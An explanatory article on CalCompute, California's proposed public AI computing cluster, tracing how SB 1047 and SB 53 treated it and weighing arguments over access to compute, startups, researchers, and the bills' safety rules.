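# CalCompute: California's planned public computing cluster in SB 1047 and SB 53

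## What is CalCompute, and why was it proposed?

CalCompute is a planned cluster of computers for artificial intelligence work. California would own it and open it, over the internet, to university researchers, startups and community groups. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed it in two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 calls for a report on how to create the cluster, although supporters often spoke of both bills as creating it. Even that part of the law depends on money from the Legislature. As of December 2026, CalCompute is still a plan. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), published December 1, calls it "a proposed public computing resource" and says a group of researchers is preparing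 the report, due by January 1, 2027.

Most of the text of both bills concerns safety rules for the companies that train the largest AI models. A public computer center is an odd addition to such rules, and it was proposed partly because AI research is expensive.

### Compute, and who can afford it

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against a large body of data, and every adjustment requires calculations. Running the finished model also takes compute, and so does testing it, since a tester has to run it many times.

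A cluster is a large set of these chips wired together so they can work on one job. A cloud platform is a service that lets people use such machines remotely without owning them. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* explains that commercial cloud providers build, rent or manage the hardware and sell access to it. CalCompute would be both a cluster in California and a platform through which outsiders could log in to use it.

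Both bills single out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for recent AI hardware, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach that threshold. Three hundred such chips would need more than ten years, and a hundred thousand would need just under twelve days, assuming no time is lost to coordination between chips.

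Russell Wald, executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have access to only a few hundred advanced GPUs, while big technology companies have hundreds of thousands. This gap prevents universities from building the most advanced kind of model to study, but it does not stop their AI research altogether, because most academic projects need far fewer than 10^26 operations.

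That matters because the companies keep their best models at least partly closed. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that wanted to study how to prevent a model from giving users instructions for bioweapons. That research requires access to a model's inner workings, so the group built its own models from scratch, Marketplace reported. It relies on grants and donated cloud services. Biderman also said independent researchers are needed because companies may avoid publishing findings that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer.

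According to an analysis in Lawfare, specialized chipmaking inputs and high demand keep chip prices very high, and universities can't afford to buy enough chips for a state-of-the-art cluster or to rent GPUs in large numbers. Some California colleges have started building their own data centers and AI products anyway. *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) attributes this to their wish to save money and avoid data security risks.

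### The two bills in brief

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the more demanding of the two bills. It applied to "covered models", which were above the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, described these as substantially more powerful than any system then in existence. The bill also applied to some developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model, which means retraining it for their own purposes. It calculated that cost using the average market rate for cloud compute, according to the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* on AGORA, a public database of AI laws.

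Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. An amended version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, also prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The same version required an outside audit every year from January 1, 2028, and a later text of the bill moved the start up to January 1, 2026. The state attorney general could have sued developers. Companies that sell computing power would also have had duties, according to Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

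The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting that it covered only large and expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

Newsom then convened a working group of experts on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The group published its final report in June 2025, but Wiener had already introduced SB 53 that January. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) records that in early March the bill contained the CalCompute plan and protections for whistleblowers, both carried over from the vetoed bill. The rules for developers came later and followed the working group's recommendations. An analysis for the California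 Assembly described the result as narrower than SB 1047 and as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Wiener may have included CalCompute in SB 1047 partly to make unpopular rules easier to accept. But for some months in 2025 he proposed the cluster without any safety duties, which suggests that he also valued it for its own sake.

The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the 10^26 line and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies have to:

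- publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

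Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and neither group may retaliate against such employees for disclosing serious dangers. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer largely chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalize it for breaking its published commitments. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes this design as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

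### The case for a public option

Senator Scott Wiener gave two reasons for the cluster when he introduced SB 1047. The first, an economic one, was that CalCompute would promote the growth of the AI industry by letting startups, researchers and community groups help develop large-scale systems. The second was that wider participation would help to "align" those systems with what communities in California value and need, according to his office. The idea is that AI will serve a wider range of people if a wider range of people can build it. Wiener used "align" in a broader and more political sense than AI researchers, who usually mean the technical problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend.

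The fuller argument came from one of SB 1047's sponsors, which in California are outside organizations that back a bill and often help draft it. The bill had three, and they jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Of the three, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth organization that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action was interested in who controls the market. It is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, whose stated aim is to build "economic power for all Americans".

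Economic Security California Action's announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), describes the cluster before the safety tests. Teri Olle, the group's director, argued in it that the money and computing power AI requires shut out people who may have the next breakthrough in science or medicine. Computer Says Maybe's *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a podcast episode from before the veto, says Olle helped with the CalCompute part of the bill and compares the cluster to a "public library for compute". The group also co-sponsored SB 53, and its *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) calls the cluster a "public option".

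A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private sellers, for people who cannot afford the private services or dislike their terms. Natalie Foster, president of the related Economic Security Project, gave the longest explanation of the reasoning in a 2025 CalMatters commentary, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. Foster argued that building an advanced model takes a great deal of compute, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply. These companies can therefore decide who gets into the AI business and on what terms, and they have their own AI products to protect. Foster proposed a publicly funded, publicly run network that would complement the private providers without the pressure to make a profit, and compared it to the Postal Service and public investment in broadband.

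The idea was also circulating outside California. Foster pointed to Empire AI, a $400 million computing consortium of universities in New York, and to the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource. Foster also cited the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), which Sitaraman later wrote with Karun Parek, grew out of a conference that the Economic Security Project co-hosted. The security researcher Bruce Schneier makes a related case in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, but he emphasizes the big technology companies' ethical record more than their market share.

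The argument's premise about concentration holds up fairly well. Tech Policy Press reports that the three companies control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a similar view of their position, arguing that AI developers need ever more compute and that the firms renting it out gain from that dependence. However, the two-thirds figure covers cloud services of every kind, so it is weak evidence about who controls AI chips in particular. Meta and xAI have also amassed vast numbers of GPUs.

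The argument that concentration calls for a public cluster is weaker. If chips are expensive because inputs are scarce and demand is heavy, as the Lawfare analysis argues, California would pay the same high prices as everyone else, and a state cluster could not make compute cheap. It could provide compute below cost to people the market leaves out, with taxpayers or donors covering the difference. That is a respectable role for a state, much like running a public library, but it is less than the sponsor, Economic Security California Action, promised when it wrote that CalCompute would "disrupt concentration" in the industry. It is hard to see how a project of Empire AI's size could do that to companies that spend billions on chips.

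It is also unclear whether the state needs to own the machines. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works on fully open models, told Marketplace that the country needs new public infrastructure because most federal supercomputers do not suit cutting-edge AI. Hajishirzi thought the country would probably have to subsidize commercial providers too. Subsidies would get compute to researchers, but some of the money would go to the companies the public option is meant to counter.

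### Why the cluster was in a safety bill

The simplest explanation for CalCompute's inclusion in SB 1047 is that one of the bill's three sponsors wanted it. That group worried about market power and the other two worried about dangerous models, but they could all back a bill that gave each of them something. SB 1047 also reflected the concern about market power in its pricing rules, which would have required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish transparent prices and avoid price discrimination. Those rules had much more to do with small customers than with catastrophes.

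Wiener and the sponsors also argued for CalCompute on principle. One of the opening findings in AGORA's copy of SB 1047 gives the state the task of avoiding the most severe risks of AI while keeping compute accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. Olle was not alone in this view, as Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said nearly the same when Wiener introduced the bill. The argument was also politically useful because critics were complaining that the bill would hurt small firms.

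Another argument for CalCompute was that the cluster would itself make AI safer. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that it would conduct research into "the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models", and listed this before access for startups in the same sentence. The office did not explain what the research would consist of or who would do it. Olle had a looser idea of safety, in which AI built to serve the public would guard against the abuse of corporate power.

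The safety case for CalCompute became more definite in November 2026, when the California Government Operations Agency, which SB 53 put in charge of the CalCompute report, published recommendations for new AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones, including mandatory independent testing of models throughout training, development and deployment. Independent testers need computing power, and StateScoop reported that the agency proposed letting outside researchers use CalCompute to test advanced systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. Daniel Romo, who directs the group now preparing the CalCompute report, supports the recommendation but regards safety testing as "such a small aspect" of what the cluster is for. Romo's larger aim is to give communities some sense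 of control over the technology.

Compute would solve only part of the testers' problem. Researchers using a public cluster could train their own models, as EleutherAI did, or study the internals of models that anyone can download. They would still need the developer's permission, or a law requiring the developer to grant access, to do the same with a closed model.

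## What did the two bills actually provide?

Neither bill would have built CalCompute by itself. When Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, it directed a state department to hire consultants "to create" the cluster. The version the Legislature passed that August called only for a consortium within the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to write a plan for it. SB 53 kept that weaker provision. In every version, the CalCompute section depended on an appropriation (money the Legislature grants for a stated purpose), and neither bill contained one.

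| | SB 1047, February to July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants to the Department of Technology | 14-member consortium in GovOps | 14-member consortium in GovOps |
| Task | "Create" the cluster | "Develop a framework" for creating it | "Develop a framework" for creating it |
| Reports to the Legislature | Every year | Once, by January 1, 2026 | Once, by January 1, 2027 |
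| Preferred home | None | University of California | University of California |
| Takes effect | After an appropriation in a budget act | After an appropriation in a budget act | After an appropriation in a budget act or other measure |
| Mention of startups | Findings only | Findings only | None |

### How the cluster became a plan

The earliest text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), assigned CalCompute to the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's information technology projects. The department's consultants were to include people from national laboratories, public universities, and professional associations or private companies. The cluster's "primary focus" would have been research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and "fostering equitable innovation".

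The consultants' plan would have had to cover seven subjects. Most were practical, such as the prices of existing cloud providers and a process for choosing projects. Two have no counterpart in the later versions: a way to judge the harm that projects on the cluster might cause, and a review of how California's computing resources could help in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. This version also began with planning, but its stated goal was a working cluster, and the yearly reports would have let legislators check on progress.

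The change began in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18, 2024 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists several amendments that Wiener had committed to making, including one to place CalCompute in California's university system "rather than in the Department of Technology". The July 3 text, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still included the department and its consultants. The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows two later rounds of amendments, on August 19 and August 22, before the final votes, so one of them must have added the consortium.

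Wiener's commitment explains why the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed favors the University of California, but not why the task shrank from creating a cluster to developing a framework for one. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed that month's amendments to conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, but this has no obvious bearing on a public computing center. A more likely reason, though this is a guess, is that a report costs far less than a cluster.

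The August version also replaced the focus on safety research with a general aim of advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Wiener still wrote that the cluster would conduct safety research, in a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53, *CalCompute* (2025). The CalCompute provisions then before the committee did not require it.

### What SB 53 asks for

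SB 53 reused SB 1047's August 2024 wording almost exactly. In the copy that AGORA collected in early March 2025, the main differences are a deadline one year later and the words "or other measure" in the funding condition. Later amendments made the consortium temporary and assigned its seats more precisely. The result is section 11546.8 of California's Government Code, which has subdivisions (a) to (k).

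Subdivisions (a) and (b) establish the consortium and require its framework to serve at least two purposes: to encourage research and innovation from which the public gains, and to make "equitable innovation" possible by widening access to computing power. The section does not define "equitable", and a cluster open only to university researchers could arguably meet both purposes.

Under subdivision (c), the consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute set up within the University of California "to the extent possible". This is a preference, so the consortium could recommend another host if the university were unwilling or unsuitable.

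Subdivision (d) is firmer and requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to train and support its users. The support staff could matter a great deal to community groups and small colleges, which may have no engineers who can run jobs on a cluster.

No clause names the owner of the platform. The natural reading is that the state or the university would own it, and that California could not create CalCompute simply by renting machines from Amazon or Microsoft. Companies could still supply chips, software or services, but the consortium would have to describe any such deal in detail and show that it fits subdivisions (c) and (d). Subsidies for commercial cloud services, which Hanna Hajishirzi expected the country to need, could therefore supplement the public platform but not replace it.

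Most of the consortium's work would go into the framework report. Subdivision (f) requires seven elements:

- a survey of California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure;
- an analysis of what CalCompute would cost the state to build and maintain, with possible sources of funding;
- recommendations for its governance and operation;
- recommended rules of use, including a process for deciding which users and projects to support;
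- an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for strengthening it and a role for CalCompute in doing so;
- a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licensing agreements with companies and other nongovernmental bodies;
- recommendations on how to give priority to the current public sector workforce in creating and managing the cluster.

Two of the seven items on SB 53's list concern jobs, and subdivision (e) separately requires the consortium to follow labor laws and standards. An early version of SB 1047 required consultants to recommend a scope for CalCompute. SB 53's list has no such item, though the consortium would have to assume some size to estimate the cost.

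### Who would write the plan

The statutory consortium has 14 seats. The Secretary of Government Operations fills eight, four with representatives of the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories, and four with experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labor organizations whose workers are affected, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three representatives of other stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

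Like SB 53, SB 1047 had the GovOps secretary appoint eight members, a majority, and each house appoint three. It listed the eligible backgrounds, including staff from other state agencies, but didn't say how many seats each would get. SB 53 removed agency staff from the list and guaranteed labor and public interest groups a combined six seats.

None of the 14 seats is reserved for startups, a noticeable gap in a project that Wiener presented as a help to them. A founder could serve as one of the technology experts, and a small-business association might qualify as a stakeholder group, but the appointing officials could fill every seat without either. The early version of SB 1047 at least mentioned "private sector stakeholders" as possible consultants.

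Members receive expenses but no pay, and the consortium dissolves when the report reaches the Legislature. After that, no one has a legal duty to build anything. GovOps will have finished its task by submitting the report, and the Legislature can ignore it. The early version of SB 1047 put a permanent department in charge, so legislators could have held that department responsible if the cluster was never built.

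### Private donations

Under subdivision (j), the University of California may accept private donations for CalCompute if it hosts the cluster. An early version of SB 1047 was broader and let the Department of Technology accept private donations, grants and local funds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, objected to this, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The institute expected much of the private money to come from the big technology companies that the bill would regulate. It warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains influence over its regulator, and asked for limits on donors' role.

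The concern was concrete because that version of SB 1047 put its new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in the same Department of Technology that would have received the gifts. SB 53 has no limits on donors either, but it sends the money to a university that has no role in enforcing the safety rules. That removes most of the danger of regulatory capture, though a large donor might still influence which research the cluster supports.

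### The appropriation condition

The last subdivision, (k), makes the whole section "operative only upon an appropriation" for the section's purposes. Without one, the statutory consortium does not exist and GovOps has no legal duty to submit the report due in January 2027. The condition applies only to CalCompute, not to SB 53's safety rules or whistleblower protections.

SB 1047's CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only with an appropriation in a budget act, the state's spending law. SB 53 also allows an appropriation in any "other measure", so legislators could fund the work through a separate bill. SB 53 sets no minimum amount, and a modest sum for the consortium's expenses would probably be enough. A private gift would not meet the requirement, because only the Legislature can make an appropriation.

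The Legislature would therefore have to decide on money at least twice. Even fully funding section 11546.8 would produce only a planning document, and building the cluster would require a second, much larger appropriation. The Legislature would have to make the first appropriation without an official cost estimate from the consortium, because the estimate is part of the work it would fund. This is a normal way to fund a feasibility study, and it is sensible when no one knows what the project should look like.

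The Legislature's summaries did not always distinguish between planning CalCompute and building it. One analysis of SB 53 began its account of the consortium with "upon appropriation" and correctly described the consortium's task as developing a framework. A later analysis described the task as "to create a public computing cluster". Someone who read only the later one could easily conclude that the law had ordered California to build CalCompute.

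### Who could use it, and on what terms

Section 11546.8 does not specify the number of chips, a construction budget or an opening date. It does not guarantee anyone access or set a price, so use of the cluster could be free, discounted or at cost. The consortium would recommend who may use the cluster, but its recommendations would not bind the Legislature or the eventual operator.

None of these versions mentions startups in its CalCompute section. SB 1047 mentioned them in its opening finding on access to compute. A finding explains why legislators are acting and can help a court interpret an unclear passage, but it does not by itself entitle a startup to computing time. SB 53 dropped that finding and does not use the word "startups" anywhere. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 do mention "companies large and small" and the need to avoid burdening smaller companies, but not in connection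 with access to compute.

Academic researchers fare only slightly better. The section lists academic institutions as a source of consortium members, and researchers at the University of California would probably get access because the section favors that university, but they have no guarantee of it. The legislative history also suggests that academic researchers were among the intended users. In both 2024 and 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee justified CalCompute mainly by the decline of academic AI research, as universities fell behind companies in GPUs and lost staff to them.

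SB 1047's pricing rules came closer to addressing small companies directly, and Wiener defended them as a way to give smaller startups the same opportunities as larger companies. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version allowed free or discounted computing for public entities, academic institutions and noncommercial research, which would leave out most startups.

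## Did CalCompute answer the complaint that the bills would hurt startups and researchers?

CalCompute only partly answered the complaint. It could have been useful to startups and researchers, but that would not have shown that SB 1047's safety rules were harmless to them. Supporters replied more convincingly that the rules applied only to developers of very large and expensive models. That limit would have spared startups and researchers most of the direct burden, but large companies might still have stopped sharing models that smaller ones build on. SB 53's rules are much lighter, so the complaint against it is weaker whether or not California ever builds the cluster.

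### What the critics feared

The best-known academic critic of SB 1047 was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In a Fortune commentary on August 6, 2024, Li argued that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech". She wrote that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models, which a new entrepreneur cannot fully predict. She also objected to the required shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. She argued that the bill would hurt students and academics too, because they rely on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

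Li wanted more public investment in AI, but the essay does not mention CalCompute. Li wrote that university models were too small for the bill to cover, but that they would come under it "if we were to rebalance investment in private and public sector AI". By this reasoning, a well-funded public cluster could have brought more academics under the rules.

The most detailed case for startups came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In its August 2 letter to Wiener, the firm pointed out that big companies have in-house lawyers to handle safety protocols, certifications and audits, while startups would have to pay for outside counsel. Developers would have had to sign the certifications under penalty of perjury, and the firm feared that founders could face criminal charges over which risks they chose to list. Y Combinator, another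 startup investor, raised the same fear. More than 140 companies signed its letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

Business groups warned that companies would leave. The National Venture Capital Association (2024) called the bill's standards ambiguous and often impractical, and said that losing even a few AI startups could reduce state revenue. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on a California Chamber of Commerce website, concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or move away. The study shows that California had many AI companies to lose, including 32 of the 50 on a Forbes list of the most promising private ones. But it does not estimate how many would go, so its main conclusion has little support.

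Amendments in mid-August met some of these objections. They removed the criminal penalties, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, still had the same concerns while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

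### How supporters used CalCompute

Wiener cited the cluster most directly in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated August 11 and addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had criticized the bill. He wrote that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive" and that the bill tried to realize this belief "by establishing CalCompute". Teri Olle had made a similar case in a statement from Economic Security California Action (2024) when the Senate passed the bill on May 21, saying CalCompute would serve "researchers, academics, and startups who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

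Some people in the startup world liked the idea. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, as saying he was "excited to see support" for academic research and startups in the bill.

The argument came up again with SB 53. In Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (September 13, 2025), Olle called CalCompute "a public investment in the American entrepreneurial spirit" and said that commonsense guardrails "don't stifle innovation—they fuel it".

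Supporters often described the cluster as more certain than it was. In February 2024 Wiener's office said that SB 1047 "invests in" California's AI industry by establishing CalCompute, although the bill contained no money for it. Saying that the bill would "create" a cluster was more defensible then, because the bill still directed consultants to create one. That claim became wrong in August, when amendments reduced the task to planning. Yet on the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) said in its subheading that the bill would have provided access to CalCompute.

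SB 53 only ever asked for a framework, but the same language continued:

- In September 2025, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described the bill as "creating" a cluster that "provides AI infrastructure for startups and researchers".
- When Newsom signed the bill, Olle said in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that "we have an investment in the computing power".
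- KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* told readers that the legislation "would also create CalCompute".
- The synopsis of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) made the same mistake, although the body of the analysis described the task correctly.

Some supporters avoided this mistake. SB 53 co-sponsor Encode (2025) and its allies told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the consortium would "develop recommendations" about CalCompute. Wiener was also more careful in statements to legislative committees, where he spoke of a process or a consortium to help create the cluster.

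Critics rarely discussed CalCompute. Andreessen Horowitz's letter and Encina's study do not mention it. The Future of Life Institute had questioned its private funding, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, is the only opponent known to have weighed the cluster against the rest of the bill. Writing for the group in April, O'Boyle (2024) commended CalCompute, saying it "would advance innovation", but opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill's problems outweighed that benefit. Press coverage gave critics little reason to say more. Natalie Foster wrote in CalMatters that the coverage had centered on safety and that CalCompute was "hidden in the bill".

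### Why a subsidy could not settle the argument

O'Boyle's position makes sense because a subsidy can offset a burden without removing it. If a startup had to spend $200,000 on legal advice because of a new law and received $300,000 worth of free computing under the same law, it would come out $100,000 ahead. It would be $300,000 ahead if the state provided the computing and dropped the rules.

CalCompute could also offset compliance costs, such as lawyers' fees, only for those who got time on the cluster, and neither bill guaranteed startups any. SB 1047's duties did not depend on funding for CalCompute, so developers could have been complying with them for years before a cluster opened, if it ever did.

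CalCompute was better evidence of the motives of the bill's backers than of how the bill would affect startups and researchers. It suggested that the backers wanted more people to develop AI, which made it harder to portray them as simply hostile to the technology. But the bill's rules could still be burdensome even if its backers meant well.

Wiener did not mention CalCompute in his long July 1, 2024 letter answering startup investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He argued mainly that SB 1047 did not apply to startups.

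### Who the rules would have covered

SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and, after the August amendments, spent more than $10 million.

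The bill's thresholds directly address the complaint about compliance costs, because a startup below them would not have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or certify anything. In an open reply to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that her essay did not make clear how much of the bill applied only to very large training runs.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed it on three grounds. First, the firm wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and noted that several of its own companies had raised more than that. But the bill's test applied to the cost of computing for a single model, and a startup's funding also has to cover salaries, data, failed experiments and other expenses.

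Second, the firm predicted that the thresholds would soon catch many startups, because the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year and at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. However, that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three examples (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) came from a small company. The firm also overlooked the cost test. As computing gets cheaper, a model can pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and escape the rules. The R Street Institute, a think tank that also criticized the bill, warned that a competitor could therefore train a similar model six months later and face no regulation.

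The third objection was stronger when the firm made it in early August, because the bill then had no cost threshold for fine-tuning. The firm feared that anyone who modified a covered model would become subject to the law. The $10 million threshold added later largely answered this. Wiener was already presenting the bill as sparing startups before it had the threshold, so his critics deserve some credit for the clearer protection.

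Wiener argued that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, and that SB 1047 added only a narrow power for the attorney general. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts usually limit such lawsuits, so the bill would have expanded liability in practice. That may be right for the largest developers, but it does not show that a startup below the thresholds would have faced new liability.

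### Could a CalCompute user have trained a covered model?

Simple arithmetic gives a rough test of Li's warning about better-funded universities. The closest federal counterpart to CalCompute is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers run by government agencies and companies. Its reported capacity is 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. This figure is unconfirmed, so it serves here only as an assumption about how large a public cluster might be.

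At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 2.65 × 10^7 seconds, or 307 days. This assumes that one project has the whole resource and that every chip runs at peak speed without a break. A public cluster normally divides its time among many projects, which makes the wait much longer:

| Share of the resource | Time to reach 10^26 operations (new model) | Time to reach 3 × 10^25 operations (fine-tuning) |
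|---|---|---|
| All of it | 307 days | 92 days |
| One tenth | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| One hundredth | 84 years | 25 years |

Real training runs operate below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, the whole resource would need just over two years to reach 10^26 operations. The pilot also combines separate machines that could not easily train one model together.

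The conclusion doesn't depend much on the cluster's exact capacity. If the cluster were ten times as powerful, a project with a tenth of it would still need 307 days at peak. Wiener's office estimated that a run of this size would cost more than $100 million, over a quarter of the $400 million for New York's entire Empire AI project. A public program would be unlikely to spend that much on one team.

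So users of a cluster like this would rarely, if ever, train a covered model. Li would have been right only if California had built a cluster on the scale of the largest companies' data centers and let a few teams use most of it. Free access would not then have exempted those teams, because the bill priced computing at market rates.

The same arithmetic weakens Wiener's claim that CalCompute would let startups and researchers help develop large-scale systems. A cluster of this size could support a lot of useful research, but few startups could realistically use it to train a model that rivals the leading companies' best.

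### Could the rules have hurt people they did not cover?

The bill could also affect people who had no legal duties under its thresholds. The most serious remaining objection was that large developers would respond by keeping their models closed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported the fear that companies like Meta would do so to reduce their liability, leaving small startups worse off. A startup that builds its product on a free Meta model would then have to find another model or pay for a closed one.

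This was plausible because developers have little control over a model once others have downloaded it. The $10 million threshold may even have strengthened their incentive to keep models closed, because it would have spared small companies that modified a covered model but left the original developer with some responsibility for what the modified version did.

Wiener answered part of this objection well in his letter to Lofgren. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their own possession, so the "kill switch" did not apply to copies that others had downloaded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also noted amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Andreessen Horowitz thought this limit protected modified copies but not the original model. If the firm was right, the rule would have made it very hard to release a covered model openly,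 since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Wiener's clear statement of intent made that reading less likely to prevail, but it did not remove the liability concern.

There was some evidence that regulation can make companies hold back products. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently decided not to offer certain AI models or features in the European Union because of its rules. But those rules differed from SB 1047, and withholding a product from one region is not the same as ending open releases everywhere. Wiener noted that the biggest developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the testing would not have changed their plans much. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can know what Meta would have done under it.

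CalCompute would have been a poor remedy if Meta had closed its models. Llama 3.1-405B took more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so a cluster the size of the NAIRR pilot would have needed at least 92 days at full capacity to train a replacement. Researchers could have used the cluster to study or adapt models that were still open, but they could not have kept up with a company that regularly released new models.

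### How SB 53 changed the argument

SB 53 weakened the complaint by reducing the rules themselves. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Wiener's office said the law "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". These changes remove most of the reason Meta might have had under SB 1047 to stop releasing its models openly, and KQED reported that Meta called the new law a positive step.

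Legislators also changed the bill to protect small companies. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting it to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised that threshold to $500 million for its heaviest duties. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly.

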